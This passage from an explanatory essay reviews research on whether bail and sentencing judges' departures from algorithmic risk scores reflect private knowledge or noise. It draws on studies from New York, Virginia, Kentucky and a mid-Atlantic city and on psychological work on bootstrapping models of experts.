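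Economists call the harm to the teenager an omitted payoff, an aim the decision-maker pursues but the model's target outcome leaves out. Kleinberg and colleagues explain the danger by contrasting bail with sentencing. A model can predict whether a convicted person will offend again, but a sentencing judge also has to consider deterrence, retribution and remorse. Even if the model predicts reoffending better than she does, she may not be bad at predicting it, and following the model may not produce better sentences. The researchers chose to study bail because the law gives bail judges fewer aims.

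Even bail judges may have more than one aim. New York law told them to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court, but they might also have worried about new crimes. Kleinberg and colleagues could check this second aim because the records included arrests. They found that releasing people according to their predicted risk of missing court would also have reduced arrests, including arrests for violent crime. An analyst can do the same for any aim that can be measured in the data, but many cannot. UChicago Crime Lab (2024), in a report on New York's judges, gives the example of a judge who is more lenient towards people with unusual family circumstances.

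A judge's information can be hard to separate from her aims. For example, a judge may learn that a defendant is the only carer for two small children and release her against the model's recommendation. The judge may believe that a woman with two children at home is unlikely to flee, which is a prediction based on private information, or that the children would suffer if their mother went to jail, which is not a prediction about misconduct. The fact and the decision are the same in both cases. The second reason may be a good one, but it doesn't show that the judge can predict misconduct better than the model.

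The outcome in the data may also be a poor measure of the one that matters. *Leveraging Expert Consistency* calls the difference a construct gap. Court records may not distinguish defendants who fled the state from those who forgot the date, and arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on what people do. Suppose a judge cares only about flight and is good at recognising people who will flee. She detains them, so they never appear in the data as having missed court. Most of the missed dates in the data then belong to forgetful people she was content to release. A model trained on these records will predict forgetfulness well, and the judge will look worse by comparison.

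Sentencing in Virginia provides evidence of judges pursuing another aim. In the early 2000s, the state's courts began using risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, to keep many low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders who scored just low enough to be recommended for an alternative to incarceration with those who scored just too high. Those with the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter, so judges evidently paid attention to the scores. But they gave an alternative punishment to fewer than half of the people for whom the system recommended one.

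The judges departed from the recommendations especially for young defendants, who have high scores because youth is among the strongest predictors of reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had followed the recommendations in every case, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by only 4. The judges' extra information can't easily explain this, because age was already one of the model's inputs. Stevenson and Doleac attribute it instead to a long sentencing tradition of treating young people as less to blame. The published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), describes the pattern of departures more cautiously, as "suggestive of alternative objectives".

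The scores produced no robust fall in reoffending, and Stevenson and Doleac think judges' leniency towards the young is part of the reason. Another reason may be that reoffending is very hard to predict, since even a model they built explained less than 3 percent of the variation in it. They also considered whether imprisonment made high-risk people more likely to offend, which would have cancelled out the benefit of locking them up, but found no sign of this.

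Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research, including the New York study, may have exaggerated how often judges make mistaken predictions, since bail judges probably dislike jailing teenagers too. This is plausible but is a conjecture, because they studied sentencing, where the law allows judges to consider blame. Having a different aim also doesn't automatically justify overriding the algorithm. Judges in Virginia were also more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores.

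### Judges who have something to lose

A judge's aims may include protecting her own reputation. The newspapers can name her if she releases a man who then commits a serious crime, but nobody will find out if she jails a man who would have caused no trouble. In the notation above, the possibility of blame adds to *b* and lowers her threshold, so she detains people she would release if she were thinking only of them and the public.

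Albright's study of Kentucky offers indirect evidence that this matters. Before the law changed in June 2011, pretrial officers could already tell judges whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high, and they calculated it the same way afterwards. The new law added a recommendation of lenient bail for low and moderate risks. If a recommendation affects judges only by informing them about risk, this one should not have affected judges who already knew the risk level.

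Lenient decisions in low-risk and moderate-risk cases rose by about 50 percent relative to high-risk cases. The recommendation may not have caused all of that increase, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before. To estimate how often judges had already used the level, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changed but the recommendation did not. The way decisions changed there suggested that judges had already used it in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she estimated that the recommendation alone raised lenient bail by 30 to 40 percent in cases close to the boundary between moderate and high risk.

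She also examined people facing only misdemeanour charges who had none of the score's risk factors. A judge hardly needs an algorithm to see that such people are low-risk, yet the rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for them as well.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to judges, because a judge could say she had followed the state's advice if a released defendant committed a crime. Suppose a judge had considered both kinds of mistake equally bad, and the recommendation halved the harm she attached to misconduct. Her threshold for jailing a defendant would rise from a 50 percent risk to 67 percent. She would now release a man with a 60 percent risk whom she would have jailed before, although nobody had learned anything new about him.

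The study doesn't measure fear of blame directly. Judges may also have deferred to the legislature's opinion that money bail was too common. Or they may have followed the recommendation because it was easier, since overriding it required a reason, although saying "flight risk" to the officer on the phone was enough. Whichever explanation is right, a change in advice altered many decisions while the information about defendants stayed the same.

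### Choices that no private information could explain

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, shows exactly when an analyst who knows neither a judge's aims nor her private information cannot prove her wrong, and what would let the analyst do so. He asks whether any combination of aims and private information could make her decisions the best ones, assuming her beliefs about risk are accurate given the recorded facts. If none could, she is making what he calls systematic prediction mistakes.

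Without further assumptions, some combination of aims and private information could always explain a judge's decisions. If every recorded fact may affect her aims, an analyst can explain any odd decision by supposing that she cares about that kind of defendant. If detained defendants might have behaved in any way at all, the analyst can suppose that she saw something decisive about each person she jailed. To test her decisions, the analyst therefore has to restrict both which facts may affect her aims and how detained defendants might have behaved.

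The analyst must first assume that some recorded facts matter to the judge only because they help to predict the outcome. Rambachan, for example, allows that a judge may treat defendants differently because of their race, but assumes that she cares about earlier missed court dates only as a guide to future ones. The analyst must also set limits on how detained defendants would have behaved if released, and quasi-random assignment provides these limits as described above.

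The test follows from the idea of a threshold. Take defendants who are alike in every respect that may affect the judge's aims, so that one threshold, t, applies to them all. Divide them into groups by their other recorded facts, such as how many court dates they have missed. If the judge estimates risk accurately from everything she knows, then each person she releases has a risk no higher than t, and each person she detains has a risk no lower than t. The same must be true of averages, so for any two groups A and B,

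rate among those released in A ≤ t ≤ rate that those detained in B would have had.

Good private information can change which people in a group the judge releases, but it cannot reverse this order. Rambachan calls such a reversal misranking.

Suppose the people in group A have missed several court dates, and half of those the judge releases miss another. The people in group B have clean records. She releases ten of every 20, and one of the ten misses court. The most lenient judges release 18 of every 20 comparable people, and two of the 18 miss court. Even if the two they detain would also have missed court, at most four of every 20 would miss court if released. One of those four is among the people our judge released, so her ten detainees include at most three, or 30 percent. Her choices are consistent only if her threshold for detention is both at least 50 percent and at most 30 percent,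 which is impossible. She can't reply that she saw something alarming about the people with clean records she detained, because if she had been right, more than three of the ten would have missed court if released.

The judge with the 20 identical scores passes the test. She released people with a misconduct rate of 20 percent and detained people whose rate might have been as high as 70 percent, so any threshold between those two rates would be consistent with her decisions.

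Rambachan applied the test to New York's bail judges between 2008 and 2013 and found that at least 20 percent of them made systematic prediction mistakes. The true share could be higher, because a judge can make many mistakes and still pass if the limits on the missing outcomes are wide. The judges who failed tended to underreact to defendants' records. They saw too little difference in risk between defendants whose records made them very safe and those whose records made them very risky, and their clearest mistakes concerned these two groups. The Crime Lab report describes the same project, so it is not independent confirmation.

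Rambachan makes weaker assumptions than Kleinberg and colleagues did in their earlier New York comparison. They pooled all the judges and compared them with a model. According to Rambachan, this requires assuming that judges share the same aims and private information, and that their aims do not vary with the defendant's characteristics. He tested each judge separately and made none of these assumptions.

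Rambachan still had to assume something about judges' aims, and a judge may fail his test because she violates that assumption. For example, a judge might think it wrong to jail homeless people, many of whom have missed court dates because the notices never reached them. She might predict their behaviour perfectly, release them anyway, and fail. Rambachan partly answers this by repeating the test under several assumptions about which facts may affect a judge's aims, but no list of recorded facts can cover every aim a judge might have.

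Passing is not evidence of private information either, because a judge who knows nothing beyond the records will pass if she releases people strictly in order of an accurate risk score. A judge who fails may still have information that the model lacks. For example, she might give far too little weight to a long history of missed court dates but be right about a man whose employer has just vouched for him.

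Rambachan estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who made systematic mistakes. He measured the results by combining the rate of missed court dates with the detention rate, under the least favourable assumptions about the missing outcomes. Replacing these judges only in the extreme cases where they made those mistakes never made results worse, and improved them by up to 20 percent. Replacing them in all cases could help or harm, depending on the weights he gave to detention and missed court dates, and with some weights the results were up to 25 percent worse than the judges' own. Because these are worst-case figures, they do not prove that the judges had useful knowledge about the less extreme cases, but they are a reason not to assume that judges who misread the clearest records have nothing to add elsewhere.

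## When judges depart from their own pattern, is it knowledge or noise?

A judge may predict less accurately than a risk model because she weighs the recorded facts badly, for example by giving too little weight to a string of missed court dates. In that case, we can't infer the quality of her private information from her performance, and it might be excellent. To isolate the effect of what she sees beyond the record, researchers compare her with a model of judges' decisions instead of a model of defendants' behaviour. The test has four steps.

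1. Collect the recorded facts about many defendants, along with the decision a judge made about each.
2. Train a model to predict, from those facts alone, how likely a judge is to release a given defendant. The model never learns how anyone behaved afterwards.
3. Rank a new set of defendants by that likelihood and release them on paper, starting from the top, until the share released equals the judges' own.
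4. Compare the resulting misconduct with the misconduct under the judges' real decisions.

The model in step 2 is the predicted judge. It reproduces judges' habits, including the bad ones, so if judges usually disregard missed court dates, its predictions do too. It leaves out whatever made a judge treat one man differently from others with the same record. Suppose judges release nine in ten men who face a shoplifting charge and have one old conviction, and a judge then jails such a man. Something outside the data must have influenced her decision, perhaps a remark from his lawyer or a headache.

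Economists usually assume that judges depart from their own pattern because they have useful information. If so, the predicted judge is what Kleinberg and colleagues call an "information-impaired" copy of the real judges, and it should do worse than they do. If it does better, the judges' departures did more harm than good.

Selective labels can spoil this test as well, since the predicted judge would release some people whom real judges jailed. Contraction avoids the problem.

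### Bootstrapping

The idea comes from psychology, where Goldberg (1970) asked in *Man versus Model of Man* whether a formula that imitates a clinician could be more accurate than the clinician. He thought it might, because a clinician "has his days", when boredom, tiredness or illness leads him to judge the same evidence differently, which can only make him less accurate. A formula that captured his usual way of weighing the evidence would remove this variation. But it would also lose any valid insight too subtle for it to express, so the answer depended on whether the variation hurt his accuracy more than the insight helped it.

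Goldberg used ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic after seeing only the patients' scores on the 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. All the patients already had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores, without using the diagnoses. On average, the psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the formulas' predictions had a correlation of 0.31.

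The difference is small, and in one of the seven groups of patients the psychologists were clearly better than their formulas. But the formulas also did better than the psychologists when Goldberg built them from a small set of cases and tested them on new ones.

Goldberg's analysis also shows where the difference comes from. It uses four quantities:

- R is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best linear formula for predicting them.
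- S is the correlation between a psychologist's ratings and the formula that imitates them.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas.
- C is the correlation between the psychologist's departures from his own formula and the part of the diagnosis that the best formula misses.

The accuracy of the imitating formula is GR. The accuracy of the psychologist is

GRS + C√(1 − R²)√(1 − S²).

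For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, R was 0.46, S was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The formula's accuracy was therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. If the psychologist's departures had been worthless, C would have been zero and his accuracy would have been 0.31 × 0.77, or 0.24. His actual accuracy was about 0.28, so his departures contained some valid insight, but not enough to make up for the inconsistency that came with them.

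Goldberg also averaged the 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient. These averages had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, against 0.33 for a formula that imitated them. Averaging cancels out much of the random error in individual ratings but preserves any insight the psychologists share. Once averaged, the departures that had made individuals less accurate seemed to help slightly, although the advantage is too small to be strong evidence.

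None of this insight was private information, because the psychologists saw only the 11 scores. They must have been picking up combinations of scores that a linear formula cannot represent. Robyn Dawes studied people who had more information. In *A case study of graduate admissions* (1971), he compared a university committee's judgments of applicants with the students' later success. A linear combination of the variables the committee considered predicted success better than the committee did. Dawes reported that a formula that merely imitated the committee also did better.

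Committee members could reply that they look for qualities the conventional variables miss. Dawes answered that they could describe these qualities only vaguely and had no way of assessing them. Their judgment was also less accurate than either of two conventional variables alone, and he concluded that trying to assess the other qualities had made it worse. That doesn't quite follow, since the committee might have been right about those qualities but misused the conventional variables. His conclusion is better supported by the committee's predictions being less accurate than those of a model that imitates it, because the model weighs the conventional variables in the same way. But Dawes could observe success in graduate school only for admitted students, so his comparison also suffers from selective labels.

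Psychologists call this method bootstrapping, because it improves people's judgments using only the judgments themselves. (Statisticians use the same word for an unrelated technique.) In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes distinguishes a bootstrapping model, fitted to a person's predictions, from an actuarial model, fitted to the outcomes. He reports that both had outperformed human judges.

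*The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* reports that formulas beat clinical intuition even when they give every variable the same weight. Bootstrapping may therefore work mainly because the model applies some sensible rule in every case, rather than because it distills the expert's wisdom. This doesn't justify the expert's departures, since she would still have done better by sticking to her own rule.

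### Bail judges in New York City

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and their colleagues applied the test to bail. Their data cover 758,027 defendants in New York City whom judges decided whether to release between 2008 and 2013. They left out people whose cases ended at the first hearing and people the police had sent home with a ticket to appear in court. Judges released 73.6 percent of the defendants, and 15.2 percent of those released missed court.

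The researchers gave their models each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including earlier missed court dates. They built their risk model from hundreds of small decision trees, a method that can learn how facts matter in combination. A predicted judge of this kind can reproduce many subtle uses of shared facts that Goldberg's linear formulas could not. When a real judge departs from it, the reason is therefore more likely to lie outside the data.

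Judges had a good deal of information that was not in the researchers' data. They saw every charge, whereas the researchers had details only of the most serious one. They also saw the defendant's demeanour and clothes, and received a recommendation from a local non-profit organisation. The organisation used a six-item checklist that included whether the defendant had a phone, a local address, a job or school to attend, and someone who was expected to come to court. These facts could plausibly help to predict a missed court date if judges used them well.

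Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the study's model of defendants' behaviour ranked in the riskiest 1 percent. They may have had good reason to think these people were safe, but 56.3 percent of them missed court. The defendants they jailed may have been riskier still, so the judges may have had some ability to tell them apart. But stricter judges drew their extra detentions from the whole range of predicted risk. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the others detained 13 percentage points more defendants and reduced missed court dates by 18.7 percent. According to the 2017 working paper, the same number of extra detentions would have reduced them by 32.9 percent if judges had started with the riskiest people.

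The researchers also estimated what would happen if New York based every release decision on predicted risk, using "crime" in the city's data to mean missing court. In the 2018 journal version, this would cut crime by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the detention rate, or cut detention by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. The gains were smaller in a national dataset of 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties, where crime would fall by 18.8 percent or the number of people in jail by 24.5 percent.

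Unrecorded facts could distort these estimates, but the two checks described earlier suggest that they do not explain all of the gains. Those checks covered lenient judges' screening and the worst that detained people could have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues also confirmed that, within the same courthouse, weekday and year, lenient and strict judges received defendants with similar records. They looked at whether crowded jails could explain the judges' choices, and tested a model trained on one period against decisions from a later one.

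But even if the gains are real, they do not show why judges erred. Judges may have misread the records, as Rambachan later found that many did, or been misled by things outside the records. The predicted judge misreads the records as often as they do, so it can beat them only if their departures from their usual pattern were harmful on balance. It did beat them, by what Kleinberg and colleagues describe as a wide margin. They suggest that a judge's mood may have affected her decisions, or that she gave too much weight to something vivid, such as a defendant's appearance, but the test cannot identify the cause.

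Some apparent departures may reflect whether defendants could afford bail rather than what judges decided. New York's judges often set money bail, and the researchers counted a defendant as released if he got out. If a judge sets the same bail for two men with the same record, one may go home because his family has the money while the other stays in jail. In the data, she appears to have treated them differently. The researchers report that their handling of money bail makes little difference to their results, but this possibility is still a reason to be cautious about blaming every unexplained difference on a judge's whim.

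The study's 2017 working paper concludes that the unobserved influences on judges "create noise, not signal", which sounds as if the judges had no useful private information. The 2018 version concludes that "on net, the costs of inconsistency outweigh the gains from private information", which allows that there may have been gains. Only the later wording follows from the test, and the difference matters to anyone deciding whether to listen to judges.

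### How noise can hide knowledge

An invented example shows why. Suppose that judges' usual pattern makes perfect use of the recorded facts, so that the predicted judge's estimate of each defendant's risk is p, the best estimate from the record. A particular judge also has private information. If she used it perfectly, it would move her estimates away from p with a variance of 1. If one unit is 10 percentage points, her information would typically raise or lower her estimate by about 10 points. But she also adds noise with a variance of 2, which is unrelated to the defendant's risk and typically moves her estimate by about 14 points. The example leaves out the error that even the best possible estimate would make.

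The judge's remaining average squared error is 2, because she has all the knowledge but also all the noise. The predicted judge has neither, so its error is 1, the value of the information it lacks. In the notation of the first section, E[(J − m)²] is 2 and E[(m − p)²] is 1, so the judge fails the test for improving on the score.

Now consider a rule that starts from the predicted judge's estimate and moves a third of the way towards the real judge's. It misses two thirds of her knowledge and takes on one third of her noise, so its error is

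(2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 2 = 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3.

The rule is more accurate than either of them. If the record suggests a risk of 20 percent and the judge thinks it is 50 percent, the best estimate is 30 percent. A court that ignored her would discard useful information, even though she is much less accurate than a model of judges' usual decisions.

In general, the best weight for a judge's departures is the variance of her knowledge divided by the combined variance of her knowledge and her noise. The predicted judge outperforms her when the noise has the larger variance, which puts that weight below one half. So if the predicted judge outperforms her, her departures should get less than half the weight she gives them, but not necessarily zero.

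An analyst also can't tell from the size of the loss how much the judge knows. The judge in the example has an error one unit larger than the predicted judge's. The difference is the same for a judge who has no private information and adds noise with a variance of 1, since her error is 1 and the predicted judge's is 0. The analyst can't tell these two judges apart from this difference because he doesn't know how much of the remaining error is unavoidable. Yet he should give the first judge's departures a weight of one third and the second's no weight.

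The example also explains Goldberg's result with averages. Suppose three judges see the same facts about a defendant and use them equally well, but their noise is independent. Averaging their estimates cuts the variance of the noise from 2 to 2/3. The average is then more accurate than the predicted judge, although each judge alone is less accurate.

However, a bail judge normally gives an order rather than an estimate, and a defendant can't be partly released. If the only choice in this example is between always following the judge's estimates and always following the predicted judge's, the predicted judge is better, even though this all-or-nothing choice wastes the private information in the judge's estimates.

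### One pattern for many judges

Goldberg built a separate formula for each psychologist. A predicted judge trained on a whole court's decisions instead reflects the judges' common pattern, and a judge can depart from that pattern and still be consistent in her own decisions.

Suppose three judges each hear 100 defendants, with 25 at each of four risk levels: 5, 20, 40 and 70 percent. All three know these risks exactly. The strictest releases only the 5 percent group, the second also releases the 20 percent group, and the most lenient releases the 40 percent group as well. Together they release 150 of the 300 defendants, of whom about 24 commit misconduct.

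The predicted judge learns that defendants at 20 percent risk usually go free and those at 40 percent usually do not. So if it has to release 150 people, it releases everyone at 5 or 20 percent, and about 19 of them commit misconduct. The judges all assessed risk correctly and applied their own thresholds consistently, but they disagreed about how much risk to accept. The predicted judge does better because it replaces their three thresholds with one.

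Comparing judges of similar leniency removes most of this effect, but a common pattern can still average out differences in how they weigh the record. In Goldberg's data, a formula imitating the average of all 29 psychologists was slightly more accurate than the typical formula imitating one psychologist (0.33 against 0.31). A judge's other aims can also look like noise, because pursuing them won't help her beat the predicted judge at preventing missed court dates.

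Pooling judges can also conceal the ones who use private information well. Suppose ten judges all have private information worth 1 unit, as in the earlier example. Nine add noise with a variance of 2, and the tenth adds noise with a variance of 0.25. Their average error is about 1.8, so the predicted judge, with an error of 1, beats them as a group. But the tenth judge's error is a quarter of the predicted judge's, so a court that replaced all ten would lose its best predictor. Angelova and colleagues found evidence of such judges. In their study, 10 percent of the judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it.

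## Do bail judges who override a risk score improve on it?

In Angelova and colleagues' study of a mid-Atlantic city, most bail judges did worse by overriding the risk score than they would have by following it. About one judge in ten seems to have done better, which the researchers attribute to good use of private information. The evidence that most judges did worse is fairly strong, but the evidence that private information explains the others' success is much weaker. A randomised trial in Wisconsin found that judges made fewer mistakes than a risk score, but it counted mistakes differently, so the two studies may not conflict.

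Angelova and colleagues published their work in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. The detailed estimates come from the 2023 working paper, which gives the same shares of better and worse judges as the published abstract.

### What the judges saw

The data cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A 6 for new arrests led to a recommendation to detain, whatever the other score was. About 16 percent of defendants received this recommendation, and the recommendation for everyone else was release, often with regular check-ins. Judges overrode the recommendation in 18 percent of all cases, and they overrode recommendations to detain far more often than recommendations to release.

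Besides the charges and demographic facts, the report gave the defendant's address and phone number, which the score did not use either. The judges' private information also included another official's opinion. An officer of the pretrial agency could add aggravating factors and, with a supervisor's approval, advise the judge to depart from the score. Officers did so in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. They had given such advice on 31 percent of defendants whom judges jailed against the score's recommendation, but on only 6 percent of those whom judges released in line with it.

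Judges generally decided from the report before the hearing began. Defendants then appeared by video from the jail for less than five minutes, judges usually asked them nothing, and prosecutors almost never attended. Demeanour and courtroom argument can have had little influence, so the study can't show how well judges use them in courts with longer hearings. But because the researchers obtained the reports, they could see most of what the judges had seen.

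The study counts defendants as released if they got out before trial by any route. Of those released despite a recommendation of detention, 82 percent got out on money bail, so the study's "overrides", like the releases in the New York data, partly reflect who could afford bail.

### Comparing each judge with the score

Some judges accept more risk than others, so Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the score at her own release rate. They take the misconduct rate among the people she released and subtract the rate that would have resulted from releasing the same share of defendants, lowest risk scores first. A positive difference means that her overrides increased misconduct.

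Suppose a judge releases 80 percent of her defendants and 16 percent of those released commit misconduct. The study estimates that if a court released the 80 percent of defendants with the lowest risk scores, 13 percent would commit misconduct. Her overrides therefore raise the misconduct rate by 3 percentage points.

Nobody can observe that 13 percent directly, because judges jailed some of the low-scoring people. The researchers estimate it from differences between judges.

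1. Take all defendants with scores at or below a cutoff, such as the lowest-scoring 80 percent.
2. For each judge, calculate what share of these people she released, and what share of those released committed misconduct.
3. Plot one point for each judge and fit a straight line through the 62 points.
4. Extend the line to a release rate of 100 percent, where no outcomes would be missing, and read off the misconduct rate.
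5. Repeat this for nine cutoffs, and join the results to cover every judge's release rate.

The method works only if judges hear comparable cases, which the court's rota ensured for cases heard on the same shifts. It also assumes that the line stays straight beyond the most lenient judge. At most cutoffs many judges released nearly everyone, so the extrapolation is usually short.

Without the rota, an analyst who assumed the best or the worst about every jailed defendant could conclude only that between 0 and 98 percent of judges did worse than the score. The range narrowed to between 87 and 90 percent when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or the worst about the few people she jailed.

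### Most judges did worse than the score

On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. The standard error is 0.5 points, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the result. The researchers estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the score and 10 percent did better.

In the raw data, 24 percent of judges appeared to do better. But a typical judge had only about 600 cases, so chance could move her misconduct rate by a point or two. Because most judges were truly worse than the score, more rose above it by chance than fell below it. The estimate of 10 percent corrects for this. It has a standard error of 6 points, so the true share could be close to zero or above 20 percent. It describes the judges as a group, because the researchers consider most individual estimates too imprecise to identify particular judges.

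Comparing lenient and strict judges shows why the score does better. Release rates ranged from just over 70 percent to more than 95 percent, but the people lenient judges released did not have higher misconduct rates than the people strict judges released. Their rates should have been higher if strict judges were jailing the more dangerous defendants, so the extra people strict judges jailed seem to have been about as safe as those they let go.

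By a rough calculation from the study's figures, judges could have matched the score only if, among the defendants it recommended for release, those they jailed would have committed misconduct at about twice the rate of those they released. Judges released 83 percent of all defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released committed misconduct. Following the score would have meant releasing about 84 percent. Judges released most of the people it recommended for release, and about 14 percent of those committed misconduct. For the whole recommended group to reach 15.9 percent, the members whom judges jailed would have needed a rate of nearly 30 percent. Judges with excellent private information might have picked out such people, but then misconduct should have risen with judges' leniency.

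Judges might also have had aims that the measure leaves out. The researchers tried counting only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only violent arrests, and weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. They also split defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of charge. In every version, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the score. The score was deliberately simple, and 95 percent of judges did worse than a machine-learning model that used the same inputs.

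### Worse than chance?

Angelova and colleagues also write in the published abstract that most judges' overrides are "no better than random". In the working paper, 69 percent of judges had higher misconduct rates among the people they released than if they had released the same number at random. The comparison with random release is much less secure than the comparison with the score.

Random release would produce the same misconduct rate as releasing everyone, because the people released would be a representative sample of all defendants. The researchers estimate that rate at 14.7 percent, which is lower than the 15.9 percent among the people judges released. For both figures to be right, the jailed defendants would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9 percent if released. It would be strange if they were so much safer than the people judges released, because they averaged about 16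 earlier arrests, against 8 for those released, and more than 40 percent of them were recommended for detention.

The estimate of 14.7 percent has a standard error of 1 point, and that uncertainty is enough to change the conclusion. If the true figure were 16.7 percent, the jailed defendants' rate would be about 20 percent, and judges would on average do better than chance, though not necessarily better than the score.

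The share of judges who do worse than chance also depends heavily on how the analysis is done. It is 84 percent when only new arrests count as misconduct and 20 percent when only missed court dates do. It is 14 percent for defendants charged with felonies and 80 percent for other defendants. Without the adjustment for shifts, it falls to 41 percent. The average judge still does worse than the score, but it would be rash to conclude that she does worse than chance.

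### Did the better judges know something?

To find out why some judges did better, the researchers divided the 62 judges into groups they call high-skill and low-skill. They put a judge in the low-skill group if they estimated at least a 90 percent chance that she was truly worse than the score, and in the high-skill group otherwise. A judge with an 85 percent chance of being worse than the score therefore counts as high-skill. The high-skill group has 19 members, about three times as many as the 10 percent of judges thought to be truly better than the score.

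The 19 stronger judges had misconduct rates averaging 1.5 points below the score's, while the 43 weaker judges averaged 3.5 points above it. Much of the stronger group's apparent advantage may be luck. The researchers' correction for chance assumes that judges' true differences from the score follow a bell curve. If judges' true misconduct rates average 2.4 points above the score's, and a tenth of judges have true rates below it, then even the 19 judges with the lowest true rates would, on average, roughly match the score.

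Both groups used the facts that were also available to the score in much the same way. They overrode the score about equally often and at similar levels of risk. Among defendants with the same score, both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone who was already on probation or parole. The study tested 12 of these shared facts and found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any of them.

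The researchers then built a predicted judge for each group, which released defendants according to the group's usual pattern. Defendants released by the two predicted judges had almost identical misconduct rates. But the stronger judges did better than their predicted judge, and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The table shows the average differences in misconduct rates in percentage points, where negative numbers mean less misconduct.

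| | Stronger judges | Weaker judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judges compared with the score | −1.54 | +3.47 |
| Predicted judge compared with the score | +0.20 | +0.72 |
| Judges compared with their predicted judge | −1.74 | +2.75 |
| The same, when the predicted judge also uses coded private information | −1.67 | +2.52 |

Angelova and colleagues conclude that the stronger judges drew useful private information from the cases and the weaker judges drew noise. However, the way they formed the groups almost guarantees this pattern. A judge's difference from the score equals the predicted judge's difference from the score plus her own difference from the predicted judge. If the first part is about the same for everyone, sorting judges by the total amounts to sorting them by the second part. If all 62 judges were equally skilled and differed only in luck, the lucky ones would still have the same predicted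 judge as the unlucky ones and would still beat it. The informative finding is that the groups' predicted judges perform alike, which suggests that the stronger judges do not owe their advantage to better use of the shared facts.

### Lasting differences between judges

Judges' results persisted over time, which is the best reply to the objection about luck. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and compared her performance in the two. Among the 54 judges with at least 100 cases in each half, the correlation between the halves was 0.64 after allowing for chance variation. A judge whose earlier cases suggested she was 1 point worse than another was, on average, 0.69 points worse in her later cases. Luck alone would not produce this persistence, so at least some of the differences between judges are real.

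Still, that figure has a standard error of 0.27, so the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.2. Persistence would also appear if every judge did worse than the score, as long as some were consistently much worse than others. A stricter test would sort judges by their earlier cases, then compare them with their predicted judges in later ones. The published comparisons between the groups use all the cases for both sorting and comparing.

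Even a lasting difference between judges need not come from private information. For defendants with the same score, stronger judges were 10 points less likely to set money bail, 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions. The study counts choosing such conditions as a use of private information, since a judge has to recognise what a defendant needs. But if supervision or treatment itself prevents misconduct, a judge who orders it for everyone will see less misconduct without being any better at telling who is risky. The study's measure can't separate these two explanations, because it is based on the assumption that a defendant would behave the same way on release under any conditions.

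The researchers found that judges' experience, sex, party and legal training did not predict who did well. Judges who had been police officers did worse, by about 2.5 points of misconduct. This was the only statistically significant effect among the several characteristics they tested, so it may not hold elsewhere.

### Information that was already on paper

Judges decided mainly from a written report, so most of their private information should have been on it. The court could in principle code that information and add it to the score. The researchers coded nine items: sex, race, homelessness, lack of a phone, an out-of-state address, a violent charge involving an adult, a violent charge involving a child, any aggravating factor, and an officer's advice to override the score.

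Adding these items to the predicted judge closed only 0.07 points of its 1.74-point gap with the stronger judges (last row of the table). If those judges had succeeded by weighing the items well, the gap should have nearly disappeared. The items explained slightly more of the weaker judges' poor results, 0.23 points out of 2.75, but both changes are well within the margin of error.

Weaker and stronger judges treated some of the items differently. Among otherwise similar defendants, weaker judges were 9 points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address, and stronger judges only 3 points less likely. Weaker judges also reacted less to violent charges against adults. Angelova and colleagues regard both as mistakes because they found that out-of-state addresses are weak predictors of misconduct and violent charges are stronger ones. But they do not report the results behind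 that assessment, and the items together account for little of the difference between the groups.

The rest of the stronger judges' advantage must come from something else. The researchers recorded only whether a report mentioned any aggravating factor, but judges could see which one, and threatening a witness may matter more than a vague note about danger to the community. Judges could also read the full description of the charges, which might show that two men accused of the same offence had done very different things. Further coding could test these possibilities. The remaining advantage could also come from luck, from the conditions judges imposed, or from their skill in setting bail at an amount the right defendants could pay. The study does not show how much each contributed.

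### After an unrelated arrest

The clearest evidence of noise comes from how judges treated defendants before and after an event that gave the judges almost no information about those defendants. The event was a judge's first case involving someone the police had arrested for homicide, rape or another serious violent crime while that person was awaiting trial on an earlier charge. Usually a different judge had released the person.

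Over the next four shifts, release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.7, before returning to normal. The mix of defendants had not changed. Most of the extra people detained were people the score had recommended releasing. The release rate for non-white defendants fell by 10 points, while the rate for white defendants barely changed.

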